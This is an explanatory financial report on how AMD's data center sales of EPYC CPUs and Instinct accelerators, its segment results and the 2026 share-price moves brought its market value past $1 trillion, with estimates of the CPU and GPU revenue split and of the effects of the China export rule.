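# AMD's data center business and its 2026 climb to a $1 trillion valuation

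## What does AMD sell to data centers, and what does a $1 trillion valuation measure?

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is a chip designer in Santa Clara, California. Its processors go into personal computers, game consoles and industrial machines, but more than half of its revenue now comes from data centers, the buildings full of servers that run websites, business software and AI models. On September 21, 2026, the company's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time. Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron were the only US chipmakers to reach that value earlier. *AMD joins $1 trillion club as chipmakers rally on AI-driven demand*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that AMD's shares had by then risen about 185% since the start of the year.

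### What the $1 trillion measures

Market value, also called market capitalization, is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. In AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report that US companies file with the securities regulator, the company counted 1,632,475,042 shares on July 29. KSL gave a price of $613.31 during trading on September 21. The sum is then:

$613.31 × 1,632,475,042 = about $1.001 trillion

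AMD needed a share price of about $612.57 to reach a $1 trillion valuation, and at that moment the stock was less than a dollar above that. *AMD Stock Crosses $1 Trillion In Market Value For The First Time* (Smith, 2026) gives a slightly higher closing price of $615.52.

The share count above excludes shares that AMD may issue later to employees with stock awards and to some large customers with warrants. These warrants let the customers buy AMD shares at one cent each once stated conditions are met. AMD also publishes a diluted count, which includes some of these potential shares. It averaged 1.659 billion in the second quarter, 1.6% more than the count above.

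The $1 trillion valuation is AMD's latest share price multiplied by its total number of shares, although investors trade only a small part of those shares on a normal day. It does not measure money that AMD holds or has been paid. AMD's books put its assets minus its liabilities at $67.2 billion at the end of June. The number of shares hardly changes (AMD's annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, lists 1.630 billion at the end of January 2026), so practically the whole climb came from the price. The rise on September 21 alone added about $90 billion, compared with revenue of $21.8 billion for the entire first half of the year. *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that traders were buying heavily into AI stocks in general at the time. The value can fall just as fast. A price ticker beside FinancialContent's *AMD (NASDAQ:AMD) surprises with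 Q3 sales, stock soars* (2026), a report from early November, showed $483.90 a share, or about $790 billion for the company.

A share is a claim on future profits, so investors usually compare its price with earnings. The forward price-earnings ratio is the share price divided by the earnings per share that analysts expect over the next 12 months. KSL put AMD's ratio at about 41, which implies expected earnings of about $15 a share at a price of $613.31. Nvidia's ratio had recently been 16.3, so investors were paying about two and a half times as much for each dollar of AMD's expected profit, usually a sign that they expect profit to keep growing for longer. But 41 was not unusual for AMD, whose ten-year average was 44.

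Analysts base their forecasts partly on guidance, a company's own forecast of its next results. In May 2026, AMD (2026) forecast second-quarter revenue of about $11.2 billion, give or take $300 million. Actual revenue was $11.536 billion, just above the top of that range, according to the results AMD (2026) published on August 4. The company forecast third-quarter revenue of about $13 billion, again give or take $300 million. That was above Wall Street's estimates, KSL noted, but below what investors had hoped for.

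Many profit figures in financial news are adjusted, and they can differ greatly from profits under standard US accounting rules (GAAP). In the second quarter, AMD earned $1.38 a share under GAAP and $1.66 on an adjusted, or non-GAAP, basis. The adjusted figure adds back 30 cents of employee pay in shares and 33 cents of amortization, the gradual writing-off of technology and other intangible assets that came with companies AMD bought. It also subtracts 29 cents of gains on long-term investments and includes smaller corrections for tax and other items. Leaving out amortization is fairly easy to defend because it uses no cash today. Leaving out stock pay is more contentious because each new share slightly reduces existing owners' portion of the company.

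### Two kinds of chip

A central processing unit, or CPU, is the general-purpose chip that runs programs in any computer. It is good at jobs in which the next step depends on the result of the last one, such as looking up a customer's record and then deciding what to show. A server CPU does this for many users at once. It has more cores than a laptop's CPU, and each core carries out its own stream of instructions. The largest server CPU that AMD launched in 2026 has 256 cores.

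An AI accelerator gives up some of the flexibility of a general-purpose processor to do more calculations at once. AMD's accelerators, like Nvidia's, are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed to compute the colors of many pixels at the same time. AI models need similar arithmetic. A neural network, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weights, which a computer multiplies by an input. A single pass through a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes 100 million multiplications, and none depends on the result of another. A chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can therefore do many of them at once. The weights also have to reach those units quickly, so accelerators have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory right beside the processor.

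AI companies use accelerators for training and inference. Training is the process of making a model. The computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts each weight in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text or images. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the model answers a question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, typically with a fresh pass through the network for each token. A developer pays for a given training run once but pays for inference every time someone asks a question.

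An accelerator needs a CPU, called the host, to run the server's operating system, fetch data, assign work to the accelerators and send the results over the network. If the host is slow, the accelerators, which are the expensive part, sit idle. AMD sells its newest CPUs partly on their ability to prevent this. In *AAI 2026* (2026), the announcement of its July product launch, AMD promised enough speed and memory bandwidth to keep accelerators busy. Data centers also have a great many CPUs in servers without accelerators. These CPUs have more work to do as agentic AI spreads, meaning AI that carries out a task in many steps and uses other programs to do it.

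AMD's server CPUs, the EPYC family, use the same x86 instruction set as Intel's, so most software for one company's chips runs on the other's. Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reported from AMD's call with analysts that in the third quarter of 2026 the big cloud companies were installing the fifth generation, code-named Turin, in volume. AMD launched the sixth generation, Venice, on July 23.

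AMD's accelerators are called Instinct. The MI350 series came out in 2025, and the MI450 series, which includes the MI455X, followed in July 2026 (AMD's announcements also use the wider name MI400). AMD (2026) told shareholders in March that eight of the world's top ten AI companies use Instinct chips in production. That count doesn't show how many chips each company buys. Programs run on the chips through ROCm, AMD's open software for its accelerators. Nvidia's counterpart, CUDA, is older and has many more users.

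Helios is AMD's first rack-scale system, a full cabinet of connected chips that work as one computer. Each holds 72 MI455X accelerators and 18 Venice CPUs, along with networking and software. Helios went on sale almost four weeks after the second quarter ended. The sales figures investors had on September 21 therefore came from earlier products, and any value they placed on Helios depended on future sales. Buyers of equipment on this scale measure orders in gigawatts, the electric power the equipment will draw. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs.

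### How AMD makes money

AMD designs chips and pays other companies to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produces most of the wafers, the silicon discs that each hold many copies of a chip, and GlobalFoundries produces some for older designs. Firms in Asia, including two joint ventures between AMD and Tongfu Microelectronics, then package and test the chips. After paying for all this, AMD had a gross margin of 54% in the second quarter, or 54 cents of each dollar of revenue. It spent 22 cents of each dollar on research and development and 7 cents on property and equipment. The 7 cents is a small amount for a business whose products are made in some of the most expensive factories in the world. This arrangement leaves AMD dependent on its manufacturers, and the company warns in its *Form 10-K* that its business could suffer badly if they fail to deliver enough chips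 on time.

The company kept to the same model when it moved into complete racks. In March 2025 it paid $4.4 billion for ZT Systems, which designed and built servers for large cloud companies. It kept the design engineers and seven months later sold the manufacturing business to Sanmina, a contract manufacturer.

A substantial part of AMD's data center products goes to hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, that run very large cloud data centers. Some of the chips arrive in servers from manufacturers such as HPE or Lenovo, and others in machines that contractors build to the hyperscaler's own design. AMD usually bases its sales arrangements on customers' forecasts of their needs and does not require a minimum purchase.

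In its accounts AMD divides the business into three segments. The figures below are for the second quarter of 2026, from AMD's August results.

| Segment | Main products | Revenue | Share of total | Change from a year earlier | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center | EPYC CPUs, Instinct accelerators, networking chips | $6.72 billion | 58% | +107% | $2.10 billion |
| Client and Gaming | Ryzen PC processors, Radeon graphics cards, console chips | $3.84 billion | 33% | +6% | $0.58 billion |
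| Embedded | Chips for cars, factories, aircraft and telecom equipment | $0.98 billion | 8% | +19% | $0.39 billion |

The Data Center segment earned more than two-thirds of the three segments' combined operating profit. All three segments' profits look a little higher than they otherwise would because AMD excludes about $1.1 billion of costs, mostly stock pay and amortization, from the segment results. After those costs, AMD's operating profit was $1.99 billion. AMD also reports one revenue figure for the whole Data Center segment, without separating CPUs from accelerators. The segment's lead over the others has since grown. Kovar reported that its revenue reached $8.5 billion in the third quarter, or 64% of AMD's total, up from 47% a year before.

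### From Intel's smaller rival to AI supplier

AMD was founded in 1969 and went public in 1972. For decades investors knew it mainly as Intel's smaller rival in PC processors. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's market cap hits all-time high, Intel hits 25-year high* describes roughly 20 years in which AMD's market value stayed low and unstable, generally between a few billion dollars and the low tens of billions. The Athlon PC chips lifted the shares in the early 2000s, and the Athlon 64 and the Opteron, a server chip, lifted them again a few years later. Each time, a long decline followed as AMD struggled to execute its plans and its chips lagged behind Intel's.

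AMD's turnaround came in 2017 with Zen, a new processor core design that it used in its Ryzen chips for PCs and its first EPYC chips for servers. The company's value did not reach $100 billion until around 2020, when, in the view of Tom's Hardware, investors finally believed that AMD could deliver what it planned.

Accelerators became a large business for AMD later still. It already made Instinct chips for scientific supercomputers, but its first big sales to AI customers began in late 2023, with the MI300 series. Nvidia had passed $1 trillion earlier that year. AMD took much longer to approach that value. At the end of June 2025, its shares stood at $143.81 and outside investors' holdings were worth about $232 billion. The stock's 185% rise to $613.31 in 2026 implies that it started the year at about $215, which put AMD's market value at about $350 billion. AMD therefore gained nearly two-thirds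 of its $1 trillion value in less than nine months.

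## What moved AMD's share price between January and September 2026?

Most of AMD's gain came in the second quarter. The shares started the year at about $215 and had slipped to a little over $200 by the end of March. On June 30 they reached $581.33 during trading, according to *Semiconductor strength extends tech leadership* (2026), a bulletin from the market news service Briefing.com. At that price AMD was worth about $949 billion and needed to rise another 5.4% to pass $1 trillion, which it did 12 weeks later. Tolomia, in *Micron, Intel, and AMD soared last quarter*, put the value AMD added in the second quarter at $615 billion, which is more than nine-tenths of its total gain between New Year and September 21.

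Some of this rise came from news about AMD, and some from news that made investors willing to pay more for chip companies in general. Subtracting the daily percentage change in the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies listed in the US, from AMD's own roughly separates the two. The result is only an estimate, because AMD's shares tend to swing more than the index even on days without AMD news, and AMD's news sometimes raises its competitors' share prices too.

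| Date | Event | AMD price | AMD | Chip index | Nasdaq | AMD minus chip index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4 | Day after fourth-quarter results | $200.19 | −17.3% | −4.4% | −1.5% | −12.9 points |
| February 24 | Meta deal | about $214 | +8.8% | +1.5% | +1.0% | +7.3 points |
| May 6 | Day after first-quarter results | $421.47 | +18.6% | +4.5% | +2.0% | +14.1 points |
| July 27 (mid-morning) | Monday after the product launch | $485.61 | −7.0% | −3.9% | −0.4% | −3.1 points |
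| September 21 | AMD passes $1 trillion | $615.52 | +10.0% | +4.3% | +2.3% | +5.7 points |

AMD's shares had a net gain of about $97 over the four full days in the table, compared with about $400 over the whole period. Roughly three-quarters of the climb therefore happened on other days.

### February: a large fall and a partial recovery

By February 3 the shares had risen about 13% that year, to $242.11. That evening AMD reported record quarterly revenue of $10.27 billion and earnings per share that beat analysts' average estimate by the widest margin in more than three years, but the stock fell $41.92, or about 17%, the next day.

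Briefing.com's *Notable earnings moves* (2026) suggested several reasons. Some of the revenue came from Instinct chip sales to China that few analysts had expected, so the good result looked harder to repeat. AMD's first-quarter forecast of $9.5 billion to $10.1 billion was above analysts' estimates but below the quarter it had just finished. Investors had also already priced in considerable success for the MI450 and Helios, which were not yet on sale. Reuters' *Wall Street ends down as AI worries slam tech stocks* (2026) added that the forecast made AMD look as if it was struggling to compete with Nvidia.

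AMD's results probably account for most of its loss, though it was a bad day for AI shares in general. Nvidia fell 3.4% and the data software company Palantir almost 12%, as investors moved into cheaper companies outside technology. But Super Micro, which builds AI servers, rose 13.8% after raising its revenue forecast, so investors were still willing to buy shares in AI hardware companies with good news. *Tech pressure persists as broader market sees rotational gains* (2026), Briefing.com's closing report, attributed the chip index's fall that day partly to AMD's drop.

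On February 24 AMD announced that Meta would deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's AI systems. *AMD surges on Meta partnership announcement* (2026) valued the deal at $60 billion to $100 billion over five years. The whole market was recovering that day, and the S&P 500 regained nearly three-quarters of what it had lost the day before, when investors sold companies that AI might make obsolete (Fortune, 2026). But AMD's own news clearly mattered most to its share price. The chip index rose only about a sixth as much as AMD, although it closed at a record, according to JM Financial Services' *US Indices Surge on Tech Rally* (2026). Nvidia was down around 1% in early trading, according to Reuters' *AMD clinches second mega chip supply deal, this time with Meta* (2026).

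Even so, the gain from the deal recovered less than half of what the shares had lost on February 4, leaving them at about $214, almost exactly where they had started the year.

### April to June: the $615 billion quarter

The chip index rose more than 38% in April, its best month since at least October 2000, The Standard reported. AMD rose faster, and on May 5, just before its next results, it closed at $355.26, about 75% above its price at the start of April.

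Some of the news that moved AMD's shares came from Intel. Barchart linked a record high for AMD in late April to Intel's outlook, after Intel's chief executive said that AI agents need many more CPUs per accelerator than model training does. AMD sells the same kind of CPU, so investors bought its shares as well. Subtracting the chip index's return from AMD's works poorly here, because the news concerned more companies than AMD but not the whole chip industry.

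On the evening of May 5, AMD reported revenue and guidance above estimates, but *AMD rockets higher after earnings* (2026) gave more weight to the company's longer-term forecast. AMD now expected the server CPU market to grow by more than 35% a year through 2030, up from 18% in its earlier forecast. At least 20 brokerages raised their price targets. The highest was $579, from Evercore ISI, and the stock passed it in less than eight weeks.

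The 18.9% jump that The Standard reported on May 6 was an intraday figure. AMD closed up 18.6%, or $66.21 a share, which added about $108 billion to its value. Other news helped, as oil fell almost 7% on hopes of a deal between the US and Iran, and nine of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose. Intel and the chip index each gained 4.5%, and Nvidia gained 5.7%. But *AI and earnings fuel record rally as oil eases* (2026) credited AMD's report with lifting Intel and the chip designer Arm, so the 14 points in the table may understate the effect of AMD's news. By that evening AMD was up about 96% for the year, compared with about 60% for the chip index and 11% for the Nasdaq.

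AMD's stock kept climbing after the results, rising another 11.4% on May 8. But this time the memory maker Micron rose 15.5%, and *Semiconductor rebound fuels fresh record highs* (2026) described investors buying chip shares of all kinds after a dip the day before. Micron passed $1 trillion on May 26, almost four months before AMD. The bank UBS had just tripled its price target for Micron, and the chip index gained 5.5% that day, according to *Semiconductors and falling oil prices fuel fresh record highs* (2026).

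Tolomia's figures for the full quarter show how much of this AMD shared with other companies:

| | Change in share price, second quarter | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Micron | more than +240% | about $920 billion |
| Intel | +216% | about $480 billion |
| AMD | nearly tripled | $615 billion |
| VanEck Semiconductor ETF, a fund that holds chip shares | +71% | |
| Nvidia | +15% | |

AMD's shares did far better than the average chip stock, but not as well as Intel's or Micron's. AMD's accelerators were probably not the main attraction, since Intel, which has a much smaller share of that market, rose even more. The Barclays analyst Anshul Gupta thought investors were moving money from the hyperscalers, which buy AI equipment, to the companies that supply it. Meta's fall of almost 2% in the quarter is consistent with this, but Alphabet's rise of about 24% is less so. Demand for CPUs and memory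 as well as accelerators would explain why AMD, Intel and Micron all rose so much more than Nvidia.

### July to mid-September: the product launch, the results and the summer cooling

In June, investors were already worried that AI companies' profits could not keep up with their share prices, according to Local 10's *Rebounding AI stocks pull Wall Street higher* (2026). Micron's share price had more than tripled since January. Many investors sold in July, and by the morning of July 27 the chip index had fallen more than 20% that month, according to *Semiconductor stocks gapping lower* (2026).

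A Reuters story published by KSL gave three causes for the summer cooling: doubts about how much hyperscalers were spending on AI, higher oil prices because of the conflict with Iran, and expectations that interest rates would stay high. The last two are connected because expensive oil adds to inflation, which pushes up government bond yields. Newsday reported in July that the 10-year US Treasury yield had reached 4.59%, up from 3.97% before the war. When safe bonds yield more, investors usually pay less for profits that are years away, and those profits make up more of the value of a company with a high price-earnings ratio.

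AMD launched the MI455X, Venice and Helios at an event on July 22 and 23, in the middle of this decline. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AI stocks lead Wall Street higher* (2026) reported that AI shares had just risen for two days in a row, so AMD did not cause the optimism before the event. AMD ended the launch week at $521.95, about 10% below its June 30 price, and lost another 7% the following Monday morning. Investors had known for months that these products were coming, so a launch on schedule may have given them little new information. The only hint that the launch helped the share price is that AMD had by then lost about 16.5% since June 30, somewhat less than the index, but that could have had other causes.

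AMD released its second-quarter results on August 4, after the stock market had closed. Its shares had risen more than 7% that day in anticipation. SiliconANGLE's *AMD more than doubles its data center revenue* (2026) reported that they lost the entire gain in extended trading that evening, and HotHardware reported them down more than 5% the next morning. The drop was most likely a response to the results, since it began so soon after their release, but it only returned the price to roughly where it had been on August 3.

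The stock fell even though AMD's third-quarter guidance of $13 billion was above analysts' average estimate of $12.52 billion. Some analysts had expected more than $14 billion, and an investor who bought on the afternoon of August 4 because they agreed with those forecasts would have been disappointed even by the top of AMD's range, $13.3 billion. After a quarter in which the stock had nearly tripled, many investors were evidently hoping for higher guidance.

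AMD also spent $808 million on property and equipment in the quarter, when analysts had expected $309 million. In *AMD postQ*, an analysis for S&P Global, Sharma (2026) blamed this spending for the fall in the shares. After the results, analysts raised their forecast of AMD's adjusted earnings for 2026 by 2.3% but cut their forecast of its free cash flow, the cash left after paying for operations and equipment, by 13.8%. They cut their forecast of third-quarter free cash flow by 47.2%. Andrew Rocco of Zacks Investment Research told SiliconANGLE that investors had recently been punishing companies that seemed careless about such spending, though Rocco thought AMD had good reason to spend more. Dave Vellante of theCUBE Research said that the complexity of Helios and the large amounts of scarce memory it uses were reducing profit margins.

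These explanations are compatible, and the price alone can't show how much each one mattered. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, also told analysts on August 4 that data center sales should double in 2027, but the shares still fell. In May, a better long-term outlook had sent them up by almost a fifth.

AI shares fell again worldwide on Monday, September 14. Over the weekend, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a global slowdown in AI development because of the dangers, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had supported the idea. Choe (2026) reported in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* that Nvidia lost 3.4%. The 10-year Treasury yield briefly touched 5% that day. Smith's figure of a 25% gain over the next five trading days implies that AMD closed on Monday at roughly $492, about the same as in late July.

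### September 21: who was buying, and why?

More than half of that five-day gain came before Monday, September 21. The shares rose about 14% from Tuesday to Friday, to just under $560, and then 10% on Monday. Most press explanations covered only Monday's rise.

The simplest explanation came from Thomas Hayes of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, who told Reuters, in a story carried by KSL, that "money is moving back into the AI trade." That day's prices support this, with Intel up 12.2%, Arm up 17%, the chip index up 4.3% and the Nasdaq closing at its first record since June 2. The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026) also described investors returning after the previous week's warnings. But this describes the rally more than it explains it. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields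 retreat* (2026) was more specific, reporting that oil fell to an 11-day low on hopes for talks in the Middle East and that the 10-year yield dropped back below 5%. High oil prices and yields had been among the pressures holding chip shares down in the summer.

Hayes also said investors believed AI was the only area that could do well if the Federal Reserve slowed the economy. The Fed had raised interest rates the week before, so investors had reason to worry about a slowdown, but one fund manager's opinion is weak evidence of what other investors believed.

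Another explanation involved Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Ruberry pointed out that Muse had topped Apple's chart of free downloads and that Meta is a key AMD customer. Venema (2026), in *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High*, attributed the gains of Intel, AMD and Arm to optimism about Muse. Investors were paying attention to the assistant, since Meta's shares rose 11.4% after the bank Wells Fargo raised its price target following the launch.

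The connection to AMD's contract with Meta is weaker. A free download brings AMD no revenue, and Meta had agreed to its purchases seven months earlier. If that contract were the reason, AMD should also have gained more than Intel and Arm, but it gained less. A better argument is that a popular AI agent is a sign of more work for CPUs. Intel and AMD sell CPUs and Arm designs them, and all three rose at least twice as much as the chip index. This explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from which shares rose and needs evidence from the buyers to support it. Neither KSL nor The Straits Times mentioned a new AMD order or forecast that day.

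### How much came from higher expected earnings?

A rise in the share price must come from higher expected earnings, a higher forward price-earnings ratio, or both. AMD's forward ratio of about 41 on September 21 implies expected earnings of about $14.96 a share.

For January, the next 12 months were simply the calendar year 2026. Sharma's consensus for that year was $7.68 in mid-August, after AMD had twice beaten analysts' estimates and raised its outlook. The January forecast was probably lower. Using $7.68 for January therefore gives a cautious estimate of how much earnings contributed:

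| | Start of January | September 21 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | about $215 | $613.31 | × 2.85 |
| Expected earnings per share | $7.68 or less | about $14.96 | × 1.95 or more |
| Forward price-earnings ratio | 28 or more | about 41 | × 1.46 or less |

Higher expected earnings alone would have raised the price by $204, to about $419, if the ratio had stayed at 28. The higher ratio alone would have raised it by $100, to about $315, if expected earnings had stayed at $7.68. The other $94 of the rise comes from the two increases multiplying each other. On its own, the increase in expected earnings therefore contributed at least twice as much as the increase in the ratio. If the January forecast were $6.50 instead, the starting ratio would be 33, and the separate contributions would be about $280 from earnings and $51 from the ratio.

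Expected earnings would have risen even if no analyst had changed a forecast, because by September the 12-month window ran into the autumn of 2027 and took in later, larger quarters. Most of the difference between $7.68 and $14.96 is growth that analysts forecast for after 2026.

AMD's ratio of share price to forecast earnings also varied widely during the year. On May 6 The Standard put it at 42.4, slightly higher than in September, so the rise from $421 to more than $600 over the following months came from higher earnings forecasts. Nvidia's ratio fell from about 21 to 16.3 over the same period. On September 14, with AMD at roughly $492, its ratio would have been about 33 on the same forecast of $14.96 a share. Unless analysts raised their forecasts sharply that week, the last $120 or so, which took AMD past $1 trillion, came almost entirely from investors paying more for the same expected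 profit.

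## Where did the $6.7 billion of data center revenue come from?

AMD's Data Center segment brought in $6.7 billion of the company's $11.5 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Operating income, which is profit before interest and tax, was 31% of the segment's revenue.

A year earlier the same segment lost $155 million on revenue of $3.240 billion. This comparison overstates AMD's progress, because in the spring of 2025 a US export rule stopped AMD from selling one of its accelerators, the MI308, to China and left it with chips it could not sell elsewhere. The last column of the table removes the rule's largest effects on profit. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* (Blackwood, 2026), and the others come from AMD's own results.

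| Quarter | Data Center revenue | Change from a year earlier | Operating income | Operating margin | Margin without MI308 effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $3.240 billion | +14% | −$0.155 billion | −5% | 20% |
| Q3 2025 | $4.341 billion | +22% | $1.074 billion | 25% | 25% |
| Q4 2025 | $5.380 billion | +39% | $1.752 billion | 33% | 26% |
| Q1 2026 | $5.775 billion | +57% | $1.599 billion | 28% | 28% |
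| Q2 2026 | $6.718 billion | +107% | $2.103 billion | 31% | 31% |
| Q3 2026 | $8.546 billion | +97% | $2.882 billion | 34% | 34% |

The reported margin fluctuates, but without the MI308 it rises every quarter. Blackwood links the latest improvement to operating leverage, meaning that sales grew faster than the costs of running the company. AMD's second-quarter accounts show the same pattern, with revenue up 50% from a year earlier and operating expenses up 32%.

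### How much came from CPUs and how much from accelerators?

Outsiders have to estimate the split between server CPUs and AI accelerators from what executives tell analysts. On the August 4 earnings call, transcribed in StatementDog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, chief financial officer Jean Hu said sales of EPYC server CPUs had risen more than 70% from a year earlier and sales of Instinct accelerators had more than doubled. Lisa Su added that server sales to cloud companies and to enterprises, which run servers for their own use, had each grown more than 70%.

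AMD sold more server CPUs at a higher average price as customers moved to its latest generation. Demand for its accelerators, mostly the MI350 series, came from AI labs, cloud providers, start-ups, national laboratories and governments that were building their own AI systems.

These statements are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose that AI revenue in the second quarter of 2025 was $1.0 billion. Server CPUs then made up the other $2.24 billion of the segment's revenue, if one ignores smaller products such as networking chips. If server sales grew by exactly 70%, the split a year later was:

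Servers: $2.24 billion × 1.7 = about $3.8 billion

AI: $6.72 billion − $3.81 billion = about $2.9 billion

Both assumptions could be wrong, so the next table varies them.

| AI revenue, Q2 2025 (assumed) | Server growth (assumed) | Server revenue, Q2 2026 | AI revenue, Q2 2026 | AI growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 billion | 70% | $4.15 billion | $2.57 billion | 221% |
| $0.8 billion | 80% | $4.39 billion | $2.33 billion | 191% |
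| $1.0 billion | 70% | $3.81 billion | $2.91 billion | 191% |
| $1.0 billion | 80% | $4.03 billion | $2.69 billion | 169% |
| $1.2 billion | 70% | $3.47 billion | $3.25 billion | 171% |
| $1.2 billion | 80% | $3.67 billion | $3.05 billion | 154% |

Server CPUs are the larger business in all six cases, with 52% to 65% of the segment's revenue. AMD's wording allows an even larger share, because server growth of "more than 70%" has no upper limit. If AI revenue had only just doubled from $1.0 billion, server sales would have grown 111%. But AMD would then surely have told analysts that server sales had more than doubled too, as it did one quarter later.

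Analysts' estimates fall inside this range. Sharma gives $3.9 billion for servers, up 73.1%, and $2.8 billion for data center GPUs, up 209.4%. AMD's results contain neither number, so they presumably come from analysts' models. Sharma also lists shipments of 159,000 GPUs at an average price of $18,561, which multiply to $2.95 billion, so the GPU figure could be off by about $150 million. The average server CPU sold for $1,547, about a twelfth of the GPU price. At that price, AMD would have sold about 2.5 million server CPUs to reach $3.9 billion.

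CPUs probably earned an even larger share of the segment's gross profit than of its revenue. Hu described the accelerators' gross margin as slightly below the company average, while growth in server CPUs raises that average.

However, AI GPUs contributed somewhat more than servers to the year's growth. Sharma's growth rates imply that GPU revenue rose by about $1.9 billion, from about $0.9 billion a year earlier, and server revenue by about $1.65 billion, from about $2.25 billion. This result depends heavily on how weak AI sales were in the second quarter of 2025, when the export rule affected them.

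Server CPU revenue set a record in each of the five quarters from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Accelerator sales were less steady and fell between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD posts record first-quarter results, driven by skyrocketing data center CPU demand*. The data center segment still grew by $395 million that quarter, so server CPUs must have supplied all of the growth and offset the fall in accelerator sales.

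In the third quarter of 2026, server sales to cloud companies and to enterprises both more than doubled, Kovar reported. The whole segment grew 97%, so the rest of it, mostly accelerators, must have grown by less than 97%. AMD had begun to ship the MI455X in volume, but the first Helios racks were only starting to run at customers' sites. If server revenue was at least $2.25 billion in the third quarter of 2025, as the run of records and Sharma's figures suggest, it was more than $4.5 billion a year later. That would leave at most about $4 billion for accelerators and everything else. On that estimate, more than half of AMD's data center revenue still came from CPUs when the company passed $1 trillion, largely on hopes for AI. But AI was also one reason customers wanted more CPUs.

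### What the export rule did to AMD's results

The US government restricts sales of powerful AI chips to China. AMD designed the MI308 to comply with an earlier version of the limits, but in April 2025 the government began requiring a license for that chip too. AMD applied for licenses and could not ship to Chinese customers while it waited.

As a result, AMD lost sales and was left with MI308 chips and materials that had lost most of their value. Accounting rules do not let a company value its inventory at more than it can expect to sell it for, so AMD recorded about $800 million of inventory and related charges in the second quarter of 2025.

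The charge raised costs but did not reduce revenue, so it does not affect the 107% growth figure. Without it, the Data Center segment would have had operating income of about $645 million that quarter instead of a $155 million loss. The segment's operating income in the second quarter of 2026 was a little more than three times that adjusted figure.

The charge also inflates a growth rate in AMD's August release, which shows adjusted earnings per share up 246%, from $0.48 to $1.66. The rate is inflated because AMD did not exclude the charge from its adjusted result for 2025. Hu told analysts on the call that the increase was about 82% on a comparable basis.

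### Is 107% a fair measure of growth?

The lost sales reduced revenue in the second quarter of 2025, which makes the growth since then look faster. AMD (2025) said the restrictions held back the segment that quarter but did not give a dollar figure for the lost sales. Data Center revenue fell from $3.674 billion in the first quarter to $3.240 billion in the second, a drop of $434 million, even though server CPU sales reached a record. Sales of everything else in the segment, mostly accelerators, must therefore have fallen by more than $434 million. The export rule may not explain the whole drop, because AMD introduced the MI350 series that June and some customers may have waited for it.

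One way around the problem is to measure growth from the first quarter of 2025, before the rule, when Data Center revenue was $3.674 billion. Revenue of $6.718 billion in the second quarter of 2026 was 83% higher, but that growth took five quarters, so it works out to about 62% a year. Another way is to compare half-years, which spreads the effect of one bad quarter. Data Center revenue was $12.493 billion in the first half of 2026, up 81% from $6.914 billion a year earlier.

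A third approach is to add the lost sales back to the second quarter of 2025. If the rule cost AMD $700 million of revenue that quarter, the segment's revenue would otherwise have been $3.94 billion, and growth since then would be 71%. For growth to be as low as 50%, AMD would have to have lost $1.24 billion of sales, which is hard to believe because its whole AI business brought in only about $0.9 billion that quarter.

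The 107% figure is also defensible, because adding Chinese sales to the 2025 figure makes the comparison lopsided unless AMD could still make similar sales in 2026, and there is little sign that it could. If AMD's MI308 sales to China were small in both quarters, 107% is close to the growth of its data center business in the rest of the world. AMD didn't publish its Chinese sales for either quarter, so this is a guess.

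The third quarter of 2026 is a better test because its year-earlier quarter was stronger. In the third quarter of 2025, AMD reported record sales of both EPYC and Instinct, and Data Center revenue was 34% higher than in the weak quarter before. AMD had no MI308 sales to China that quarter and took no large charge for the chip. Data Center revenue still nearly doubled over the following year, so a weak year-earlier quarter can't be the main reason for the growth.

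The effect on AI revenue alone was much larger. S&P Global (2026) reported in March that analysts expected AMD's data center GPU revenue to rise 114% in 2026, to $15 billion, which implies about $7 billion in 2025. If only $0.9 billion of that came in the second quarter, the other three quarters of 2025 averaged about $2 billion. On these figures, the $2.8 billion of AI revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was three times that of a year earlier, but only about 40% above the average for the other three quarters. The year-on-year comparison therefore overstates how fast AMD's AI business was growing before the MI450 series arrived.

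### What has AMD sold to China since?

Sales resumed on a small scale at the end of 2025. In November, AMD (2025) reported no revenue from MI308 shipments to China for the third quarter and included none in its forecast for the fourth. But AMD (2026) reported in February that it had sold about $390 million of the chips there in the fourth quarter. That quarter it also reversed about $360 million of the earlier charge, because stock it had written off turned out to have value. The net cost for 2025 was therefore about $440 million.

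The sales and the reversal together added about $430 million to gross profit in the fourth quarter, which raised the reported Data Center margin to 33%. Without them, the margin would have been about 26%, so the 28% reported in early 2026 would not have been a drop.

MI308 sales to China also make the data center segment's growth at the start of 2026 look slower than it was. The segment's revenue rose only 7% from the fourth quarter to the first. If first-quarter MI308 sales to China matched AMD's forecast of about $100 million, revenue from everything else grew by about 14%. The fall of nearly $300 million in Chinese sales could also account for some or all of the decline in accelerator sales that Tom's Hardware reported.

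AMD's August release mentions the MI308 only to explain the 2025 charge. If sales to China continued after the spring, they were probably too small to matter much in a segment with $6.7 billion in revenue.

### Did PC, gaming and embedded chips help?

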